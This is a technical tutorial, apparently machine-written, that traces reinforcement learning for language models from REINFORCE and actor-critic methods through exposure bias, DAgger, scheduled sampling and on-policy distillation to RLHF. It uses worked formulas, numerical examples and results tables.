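# From REINFORCE and Actor-Critic to RLHF: How Early Reinforcement Learning Ideas Carried Over into Training Language Models

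## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a given text. Chatbots, machine translation systems and automatic image captioners all use language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole output, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

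Reinforcement learning developed around control problems, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, and its central formulas date from the 1980s and 1990s. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers tried these formulas on translation, summarization and captioning. Since 2022, companies have used them as a standard part of building chatbots.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Its vocabulary is the set of tokens it can produce. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained an image captioner with a vocabulary of 10,012 words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens for current models.

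Let $x$ be the prompt (a question, a German sentence, an image) and $y_{<t}$ the tokens that the model has written before step $t$. Together they form the prefix. From the prefix the model computes one real number $z_v$, a logit, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every token has a nonzero probability, so in principle the model can produce any text.

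The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One token in the vocabulary marks the end. Generation stops when the model produces it, or when the output reaches a maximum length.

### Choosing the next token

Generating text requires a rule for picking a token from the probabilities at each step. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different outputs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

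Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable output. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "the" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "a" but 0.9 after "the". Greedy decoding picks "a" and ends with an output of probability 0.30, while the best output starting with "the" has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces such errors by extending several partial outputs at each step and keeping the $k$ most probable results. With $k = 2$, it finds the more probable output in this example. Ranzato and colleagues note that beam search makes generation at least $k$ times slower and typically gains one or two points on the translation metric BLEU.

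Reinforcement learning relies on sampling during training because it requires trying outputs other than those the model already makes most probable. Once trained, the model can generate text by a different method. Ranzato and colleagues, for example, trained on samples and then tested with both greedy decoding and beam search.

### Cross-entropy and teacher forcing

Ordinary supervised training needs no sampling. It starts from reference text, a human-written output $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T)$ that the model should match, and minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

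$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

A reference token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing the probability of the reference text, so this is also called maximum-likelihood training.

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to every parameter. The derivative with respect to each logit is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if it is the reference token. If the reference token in the toy vocabulary is the one with probability 0.24, the derivatives are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. A training step therefore raises the reference token's logit and lowers the others, most of all the logit of the token with probability 0.67.

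In the formula for the loss, the prefix $y^*_{<t}$ comes from the reference text at every step, whatever the model itself would have written. This is teacher forcing, which Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, describe as the standard way to train networks that generate sequences. It is also faster than reinforcement learning, which has to generate text during training. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that a present-day model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens of a given text in a single pass, but has to generate a text token by token.

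### Scores for whole outputs

Cross-entropy measures one token at a time, but users care about the whole translation or summary. Researchers have long scored such outputs automatically, by comparing their n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) with those of reference texts:

- BLEU, a metric for translation, measures what share of the output's n-grams, usually of one to four words, also occur in the reference text, and penalizes outputs that are too short.
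- ROUGE, a metric for summaries, goes the other way in its most common form and measures what share of the reference text's n-grams turn up in the output; ROUGE-2 counts pairs of words.
- CIDEr, which *CIDEr* (2014) introduced for image captions, measures how closely the output's n-grams match those of several human captions, with more weight on n-grams that are rare across the whole collection of images.

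These numbers are rough. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) warn that BLEU works poorly on single sentences because long n-grams seldom match, yet reinforcement learning uses it to score single sentences. When they scored captions written by people, using BLEU with n-grams of up to four words, the captions got 0.217 against five reference captions per image and 0.471 against forty. A caption can therefore score low just because the references use different words.

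Training also cannot use the derivative of such a score the way it uses the derivative of cross-entropy. A metric is computed from finished tokens. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in $\theta$ shifts the logits slightly, but the most probable token usually stays the same, and so does the score. When a different token becomes the most probable, the score jumps. The derivative with respect to the parameters is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps, so it gives no direction in which to improve.

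Reinforcement learning maximizes the average score over the model's samples, which has no such jumps. For example, if a prompt has only two possible outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0, the average score is the probability of the first output, which changes smoothly with the logits.

### The same process in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes a process in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, collecting rewards on the way. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, set out how the terms apply to text:

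| Reinforcement learning | Text generation |
|---|---|
| Policy | The language model, $\pi_\theta$ |
| State | The prefix: the prompt and the tokens so far, $(x, y_{<t})$ |
| Action | The next token, $y_t$ |
| Transition | Append the token to the prefix |
| Reward | Usually 0 at every step but the last, then the score of the whole output, $R(x, y)$ |
| Episode | One complete output, from the first token to the end token |

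The goal is to find parameters that make the expected reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing the prompt $x$ from the training collection. The objective is the average score of the model's sampled outputs $y$ over all prompts and samples. It is a sequence-level objective because $R$ scores the complete output. $R$ can be BLEU, a person's judgment or the result of a software test. It need not be differentiable, since $\theta$ enters the formula only through the model's output probabilities.

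*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the entire output, rather than each token, as a single action. An episode then has one step and no transitions, which makes it a bandit problem. The expected reward is the same under both descriptions as long as the only reward comes at the end. The choice between them matters when an algorithm assigns credit for the output's score to individual tokens within it.

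### What is unusual about text

Text generation is an unusual control problem because there are so many actions to choose from. In the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent can only push left or right, whereas a language model chooses among 10,000 or more tokens at every step. With a vocabulary of $W$ tokens, there are $W^T$ possible outputs of length $T$. For a vocabulary of 10,000 and the sentences of 10 to 30 words that Ranzato and colleagues had in mind, that is between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ outputs. No computer can sum over all of them to calculate the expected reward, so training has to estimate it from a handful of samples, and a model that starts from random parameters will almost never generate a good one.

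In another respect, text is easier to work with than the physical world. A robot's designer may not know exactly how the floor will respond to a step, but writing a token always produces the old prefix plus that token. As Yang and colleagues observe, all the randomness lies in the policy. An algorithm can therefore return to any prefix and try a different continuation, whereas a robot that has fallen cannot return to exactly the state it was in before the fall.

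Finally, the reward is sparse. An output of several hundred tokens typically receives a single number, which does not show which tokens contributed to it. This problem predates language models. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) considered networks that act for many time steps and receive a single reward at the end of the episode. Some methods spread the reward across tokens. Bahdanau and colleagues, for example, scored every partial translation and credited each token with the change in score it produced.

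### RLHF and two recurring problems

No formula can correctly score how helpful an answer is or how good a summary is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the score on human judgments. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. When an answer can be right or wrong, as in mathematics or programming, an automatic check can supply the reward instead of a reward model.

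Two problems recur through this history. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on prefixes from reference text and generating from prefixes the model wrote itself. Gradient variance is the noise in estimating the direction of improvement from a few samples, since different samples could give a quite different direction.

The main steps since 1983 are listed below. The dates from 2017 to 2025 come from Lambert and *ARCA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models.

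- 1983: Barto, Sutton and Anderson balance a pole with an actor-critic method, in which a learned critic evaluates the actor's moves.
- 1992: Williams publishes REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that raise expected reward by following its gradient on average.
- 1999: Sutton and colleagues prove the policy gradient theorem, which expresses that gradient through the value of each action.
- 2015: Ranzato and colleagues introduce MIXER, which moves a supervised model step by step to REINFORCE.
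- 2016: Bahdanau and colleagues train a translation model with a critic.
- 2016: Self-critical sequence training (SCST) compares each sampled caption with the model's own greedy caption.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues learn a reward for Atari games from human comparisons.
- 2017: Schulman and colleagues publish PPO, a policy gradient method that discourages large updates.
- 2019: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applies learned human preferences to language models.
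- 2022: OpenAI uses RLHF to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.
- 2024: DeepSeekMath introduces GRPO, which dispenses with the critic.
- 2025: DeepSeek-R1 popularizes large-scale training on automatically checked answers.
- 2026: The makers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 train specialist models and merge their skills into one.
- 2026: *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) improves value estimates for prefixes by supplying other scored samples from the same prompt.

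## Exposure bias: the gap between training text and generated text

Ranzato and colleagues named exposure bias for the fact that teacher forcing exposes the model only to reference text, not to its own predictions. When the model generates text, it eventually produces a word that no person would have put there. It then continues from a prefix unlike those it trained on, which makes another odd word more likely.

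Ranzato and colleagues also described a mismatch between the word-level loss and the score for the whole output. A training method can fix either problem without fixing the other. Scheduled sampling, described below, feeds the model its own words but keeps the word-level loss. Reinforcement learning on sampled outputs fixes both problems, so higher scores alone do not show which fix was responsible.

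### How errors compound

The mathematics of exposure bias comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, for example by learning to steer from recordings of a human driver. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the program only on situations in the expert's recordings. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behavior cloning applied to text, with the human writer as the expert.

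Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the errors of such a learner can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. The learner's expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

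$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a matching result for a learner whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

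For an output of 20 tokens, an error rate of 1%, an expert who makes no mistakes and $u = 1$, the quadratic bound is 4 expected mistakes and the linear bound is 0.2.

The figure of 4 is a worst case, in which all the errors originate at the first token. A model that gets the first token wrong 20% of the time and, given reference prefixes, makes no later errors has an average error rate of 1% over 20 tokens. If a wrong first token makes every later token wrong too, the model makes $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ mistakes on average. If the error rate is instead 1% at every token, the chance of generating all 20 without an error is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. The expected number of mistakes is then about 2, even if the first error makes all later tokens wrong.

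The linear bound also depends on conditions that may fail. Its $\varepsilon$ is measured on the model's own prefixes, where a model that errs 1% of the time on reference prefixes may err more often. And $u$ is small only if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a mistake cannot be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. A clumsy adjective rarely spoils the next paragraph, but a wrong line in a proof can invalidate everything after it. Both bounds also count any departure from the expert's choice as an error, although most sentences have many good continuations.

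### Labels from an expert: SEARN and DAgger

One way to aim for linear growth is to train on the model's own prefixes and still supply the correct next action. SEARN, which Daumé and colleagues proposed in 2009, does this with a search. The model produces a sequence of actions, a search algorithm finds the best action at each step, and a classifier learns to predict that action. Ross and colleagues simplified the idea in DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

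1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action the expert would take there.
4. Add the labeled states to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues proved that, with unlimited samples in each round and some conditions on the loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$ is enough for DAgger to produce a model whose cost grows linearly with $T$. In their experiments, it outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

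Step 3 is difficult for text because the expert would have to take an arbitrary prefix and name the next token that leads to the best finished output. Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that nobody can compute this for translation because the vocabulary is large and the scores are complicated. They cite an approximation that attached every possible ending of the reference translation to the model's prefix and kept the ending with the best BLEU score. It worked well only when the prefix was already close to the reference.

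DAgger works for language tasks where correct labels are easy to get. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to train a program that answers complex questions by retrieving documents one at a time and adding each to its next query. The correct next document is always one of the required documents still missing, however many wrong ones the program has retrieved, so every state has a label. On questions that need four documents, 70% of the states at the third step already contained a wrong document.

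To measure how much these mistakes hurt, Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong documents from the contaminated states. The success rate at finding a missing document rose from 20.8% to 32.1%. The questions stayed the same, so the rise reflects the harm done by the program's own errors, not the difficulty of the questions. Training on states the program reached itself made it find complete sets of evidence more often. Planting wrong documents in the reference histories achieved only about half of that gain, and most of the other half depended on collecting fresh states as the program changed.

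### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no expert. At each training step, a random draw decides whether the next input is the reference token or the model's own prediction. Mihaylova and Martins (2019) explain in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* that the probability of using the reference token falls during training, following a straight line, an exponential curve or an S-shaped curve. The target is the next reference token, whichever input the model received. Ranzato and colleagues treat scheduled sampling as an application of Data as Demonstrator (DAD), an earlier method for predicting time series.

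A fixed target can be wrong for the prefix the model has written, as an example from Ranzato and colleagues shows. The reference is "I took a long walk", and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth reference word is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". The method assumes that words in the same position play the same part in both sentences, which fails here because the model left out one adjective.

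Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the trouble goes beyond occasional misalignment. He analyzed texts of two tokens. When a sampled first token replaces the reference one, the target for the second place still comes from the reference text, which has nothing to do with the sample. The best prediction is then the overall frequency of each token in second place, regardless of the first token. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of keeping the reference token and $P$ the probabilities in the data. If the model has learned the correct frequencies for the first token, its best probability for token $b$ after token $a$ is

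$$\lambda P(b \mid a) + (1-\lambda)P(b)$$

Suppose half of the texts are "hot tea" and half are "cold beer". With teacher forcing ($\lambda = 1$), the best model never writes "hot beer". With $\lambda = 0.5$, it follows "hot" with "beer" a quarter of the time, and with $\lambda = 0$, half of the time. More data does not correct these errors, because the wrong probabilities optimize the objective. Statisticians call such an objective inconsistent. Huszár notes that at $\lambda = 0$, an ideal network would count its position in the sentence and ignore the words before it.

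Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image captioning competition. Huszár's guess is that training stopped well before it reached the flawed optimum. Translation experiments fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues started from a supervised model and compared a falling probability of reference tokens with a constant one of 0.5, in BLEU points:

| Training | German–English | English–German | Vietnamese–English |
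|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 27.4 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| Scheduled sampling, falling probability | 27.5 | 22.6 | 24.0 |
| Scheduled sampling, constant probability | 22.9 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Alignment method of Xu and colleagues | 27.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

The alignment method samples a whole translation and lets each reference word match any position in it, so a missing word no longer shifts all the targets. It scored 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than teacher forcing, which suggests that fixed positions had limited scheduled sampling.

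Mihaylova and Martins adapted scheduled sampling to transformers, the network design behind current language models. Feeding back the model's most probable word cut German–English BLEU from 29.6 to 20.6. Feeding back a blend of likely words gave scores close to those of teacher forcing on German–English and up to 1.4 points higher on Japanese–English.

### How much exposure bias matters

Many papers proposed fixes for exposure bias before anyone had measured how much harm it does. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure that harm in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both prefixes from real articles and prefixes it had written itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of real prefixes should be better, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix.

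He and colleagues divided the quality score of the model's continuations after real prefixes by the score after its own prefixes. With BLEU as the score, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, with no upward trend. When they shuffled the words of real prefixes, the corresponding ratio rose from 1.06 at 20 tokens to 1.10 at 60, which shows that the test can detect damage. Even after shuffled prefixes, the model soon returned to fairly normal text, an ability they call self-recovery. BLEU does not check whether a continuation fits its prefix, so they also compared the model's next-token probabilities with the correct ones, in an artificial setting where another model defined the correct probabilities. By this measure, the results for the two kinds of prefix, real and model-generated, differed by only 1% or 2%.

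Arora and colleagues reached a different conclusion using longer texts. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it continue until each text had up to 512 tokens. As a stand-in for the expert they used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. At each step they compared the two models' next-token probabilities, and they added up the differences. They then calculated how far this total exceeded the total to expect if errors did not accumulate. The excess depended heavily on the method of choosing tokens:

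| Method of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, 5 partial outputs | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

The method of choosing tokens does not affect the model's error rate on reference prefixes, so these differences must come from the prefixes that each method produces. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 got stuck repeating the same sentence. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, does not capture this because it is calculated from cross-entropy on reference text. It correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on reference prefixes (0.9997) but only weakly with the accumulated error per token (0.40).

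Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as nearly quadratic, but its size is still far from the worst case. An excess of 61% means 1.61 times the error expected without accumulation, whereas the quadratic bound would allow a factor of several hundred at these lengths. Their expert is also a model trained by teacher forcing, so its probabilities after a strange prefix may be unreliable too. The study by He and colleagues used only sampling and measured prefixes of up to 60 tokens, so the two studies are largely compatible: errors build up little in short sampled texts and more in long texts, especially under greedy decoding.

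Subject matter also makes a difference. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English translation models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts and four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They looked for hallucinations, which are translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated a line of the Koran about not listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines."

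On medical texts, 1% to 2% of the translations were hallucinations. On the other domains, the share was 35% for one model and 33% for a second model with a slightly modified loss. Wang and Sennrich then trained both models further with minimum risk training, which samples several translations and makes those with better scores more probable. The shares on the other domains fell to 29% and 26%, while BLEU on medical texts barely changed.

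They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the correct translation and to random sentences from the medical domain. On unfamiliar domains, the model trained by teacher forcing preferred the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave both about the same probability. Once such a model has started a wrong sentence, the source text does little to correct it. Minimum risk training increased the preference for the correct translation.

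This links hallucination to over-reliance on the prefix, but it does not isolate the effect of exposure bias. Minimum risk training changes the prefixes and also replaces the loss with a whole-sentence score, so either change could have produced the improvement. Even with this training, about four fifths of the hallucinations remained.

### A teacher model in place of the expert

Since 2024 researchers have revived the idea behind DAgger with a language model as the expert. Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities of a stronger teacher model. In the ordinary version the teacher writes the training texts, so the student learns only from the teacher's prefixes and exposure bias returns. In on-policy distillation the student writes, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities after each of the student's prefixes. The training minimizes

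$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ means the average over outputs $y$ sampled from the student. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the term is about 1.8, and training makes the token less probable. Every token receives such a comparison, and the teacher needs only one pass over the finished text.

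This quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and large when the student often writes text to which the teacher assigns low probability. Huszár had argued in 2015 that it was the right objective for generating text. Cross-entropy penalizes a model severely for missing things that people write but only mildly for producing things that nobody writes, while the reverse divergence does the opposite. Huszár considered the reverse divergence impractical because it requires the true probability of text that the model generated. Here, the teacher's probability replaces the true one.

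Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, applied on-policy distillation to models whose parameters had been compressed to fewer than three bits each. After ordinary distillation, three of these models kept on average 86% of their original performance on questions that required no generation, but only 27% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 16% on competition problems with solutions of about 3,200 tokens. Problems with longer solutions are also harder, so length may not explain the whole decline. But the way the models failed suggests that errors accumulated. In the smallest model, 70% of the MATH-500 solutions ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% before compression.

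On-policy distillation reduced that share to 17%. Across four models, the average performance retained on MATH-500 rose from 35% to 70%, much more than with the same number of extra steps of ordinary distillation. The training also rewarded correct final answers, so the teacher's labels do not account for the whole improvement.

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that the student's flawed prefixes are unfamiliar to the teacher, a problem they call reversed exposure bias. They found that the teacher gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. This alone is weak evidence, because the average of the formula above can never be negative, however good the teacher is. They also found that as the text grew longer, the teacher's predictions after student prefixes moved further from its predictions after its own prefixes.

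*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this more directly by having the teacher finish solutions that the student had begun. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer, until it did hardly better than the student. Training the student on the teacher's labels for only the first 30% of each output worked about as well as using the labels for the whole output, while using only the last 30% taught it almost nothing.

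This suggests two remedies, one of which is to give early tokens more weight. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the student scored 49.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after ten training steps with this weighting and 42.4% without it. By the end of training the scores were 49.7% and 48.0%, so the weighting mainly helped the student learn faster.

Wang and colleagues instead return to the point where the student went wrong. Their method measures the probability the teacher assigns to each reasoning step, and loosens its threshold where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. When a step falls below the threshold, the method finds the sharpest drop in probability, and the teacher continues from just before it. The training text keeps the student's faulty steps, adds a word such as "However", and then gives the teacher's correction, which trains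 the student to recover from its own mistakes. With one teacher, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 66.6%, compared with 59.4% for the best competing method. With a stronger teacher the lead was smaller, 77.6% to 75.1%. In a separate comparison using smaller models, the method did about as well as the best version of on-policy distillation.

### From labels to scores

Training on the model's own samples removes the cause of exposure bias, because the model then generates its prefixes in training as it does in use. But these prefixes come with no target for the next word, since a reference translation gives the next word only for its own prefixes, not for a generated one such as "I took a walk". A person could label them, but would have to label thousands every time the model changed. A teacher model can label them with little effort, provided that a better model exists and that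 the student's prefixes are not too unlike the text the teacher handles well.

Scoring the finished output avoids the need for labels. BLEU can compare any translation with the reference, and a software test can run any program, whatever prefixes the model generated along the way. But such a reward is sparse. Unlike a label, it does not show which token would have been better, and an algorithm still has to turn it into a change in the probability of every token.

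## The REINFORCE gradient, its variance and the use of a baseline

REINFORCE uses the reward for a finished output to adjust the probability of every token in it. It needs samples, their rewards and the gradient of the model's log-probabilities. Williams published it in 1992 for networks of units that choose their outputs at random. PPO and GRPO, now common in training language models, build on the same formula.

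### From a reward to a gradient

For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$ over all outputs $y$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum is too long to compute, and averaging over samples does not work yet, because an average over samples weights each output by its probability, and the formula contains no such weight. The chain rule supplies one. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

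$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

REINFORCE estimates the gradient by sampling a few outputs, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average, but any single estimate may be far off.

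The reward enters only as a number that multiplies a gradient, which is why it need not be differentiable. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum as well:

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score function, or score. This is unrelated to the score that a metric gives an output.

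### Williams's algorithm

In Williams's networks, each unit picks an output at random, with probabilities that depend on its inputs and weights. After each trial every unit receives the same reward $r$, and each weight $w$ changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e, \qquad e = \frac{\partial \ln g}{\partial w}$$

Here $g$ is the probability the unit assigned to its sampled output, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $b$ is a baseline. Williams called $e$ the characteristic eligibility of the weight. REINFORCE is an acronym for the formula "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".

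By his Theorem 1, the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, meaning that their inner product is zero or positive. If all weights share one constant learning rate $\alpha$, the average update is $\alpha$ times the gradient. The theorem requires that, given the unit's input and the weights, the baseline does not depend on the unit's output.

For tasks with many steps and one reward at the end, Williams gave an episodic version:

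$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b) \sum_{t=1}^{k} e(t)$$

Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to this case. The proof copies the network once for each of the $k$ time steps, with the same weights in every copy, so that an episode becomes a single trial of a larger network. A language model fits this scheme because it generates one token per step, using the same parameters each time. The sum is then the gradient of the log-probability of the whole output.

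Neither theorem shows that training ends at a good policy. Williams had no general proof of convergence, and he described a simple two-action algorithm in this family that always settles on one action. Its average step favors the better action, but it can settle on the worse one.

### The update for one token

At the logits, the gradient has the same form as for cross-entropy, with the sampled token $a$ in place of the reference token. Write $p$ for the model's next-token probabilities and $\mathbf{1}_a$ for the one-hot vector of the sampled token, which has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the token's log-probability is $\mathbf{1}_a - p$. Training software minimizes a loss, so the sign changes, and the loss gradient is

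$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = (r - b)\,(p - \mathbf{1}_a)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the model samples the second, the reward is 0.6 and the baseline is 0.4. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is 0.2 × (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) = (0.10, −0.14, 0.04). Subtracting it from the logits raises the probability of the second token from 0.30 to about 0.35.

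If the second token were the reference token, the cross-entropy gradient would be (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), which has the same direction and is five times as large. REINFORCE is thus cross-entropy training on the model's own samples, with each sample weighted by $r - b$. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes a special case in which policy-gradient training is ordinary supervised training on the correct outputs, because correct outputs have weight 1, incorrect ones have weight 0, and all outputs come from a fixed collection.

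Supervised training has no counterpart to a negative weight. With a reward of 0.1 in the example, the weight is −0.3 and the gradient is (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06). The step lowers the second token's logit and raises the other two. The logit of the first token, which was already the most probable, rises the most.

### Why a baseline adds no bias

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the average update by the following amount, apart from its sign:

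$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Moving $b$ in front of the sum is valid only if $b$ is the same for every output $y$. The baseline may therefore depend on the prompt, or on other outputs sampled independently for the same prompt. The same proof works for a single token, whose baseline may also depend on the tokens before it.

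A baseline that depends on the sampled output can distort the gradient. In the extreme case where $b$ is the output's own reward, every update is zero and the model learns nothing. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) predicts the baseline from the model's internal activations as the model writes an answer, so the activations depend on that answer. To avoid this distortion, the method samples two answers to each prompt and uses the activations from one to predict the baseline for the other.

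A baseline can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. For example, suppose one parameter $w$ controls the choice between two actions with rewards of 10 and 11. The second action has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, which starts at 0.5. At that point, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is −0.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second.

| | First action (pays 10) | Second action (pays 11) | Mean | Standard deviation |
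|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | −5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| $b = 10.5$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The true gradient is 0.25 in both cases. Without a baseline, the noise in a single sample is 21 times as large as the gradient, and averaging 441 samples would reduce it to the same size as the gradient. With a baseline of 10.5, a single sample gives the exact gradient.

A baseline also changes the direction of each step. Every reward is positive, so without a baseline each step makes the sampled action more probable, even if it has the lower reward. Williams compared this to a biased random walk, which can end at the inferior action. With any baseline between 10 and 11, each step makes the better action more probable.

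### Sources of noise

Long outputs make the estimate noisier. The gradient of an output's log-probability is a sum of one term per token, and REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same $r - b$. Each term averages zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated, and the mean squared size of their sum equals the sum of their mean squared sizes. If the terms are similar in size, this total grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

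We can show the effect by extending the two-action example to an output of 101 such choices, each with its own parameter, where only the first affects the reward. With a baseline of 10.5, the estimate for the first parameter is still exactly 0.25. For each of the other 100 parameters, the true gradient is zero but the estimate is 0.25 or −0.25 at random. Together these errors form a vector of length $\sqrt{100} \times 0.25 = 2.5$, ten times the length of the true gradient. Williams reported that episodic REINFORCE was especially slow and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past steps.

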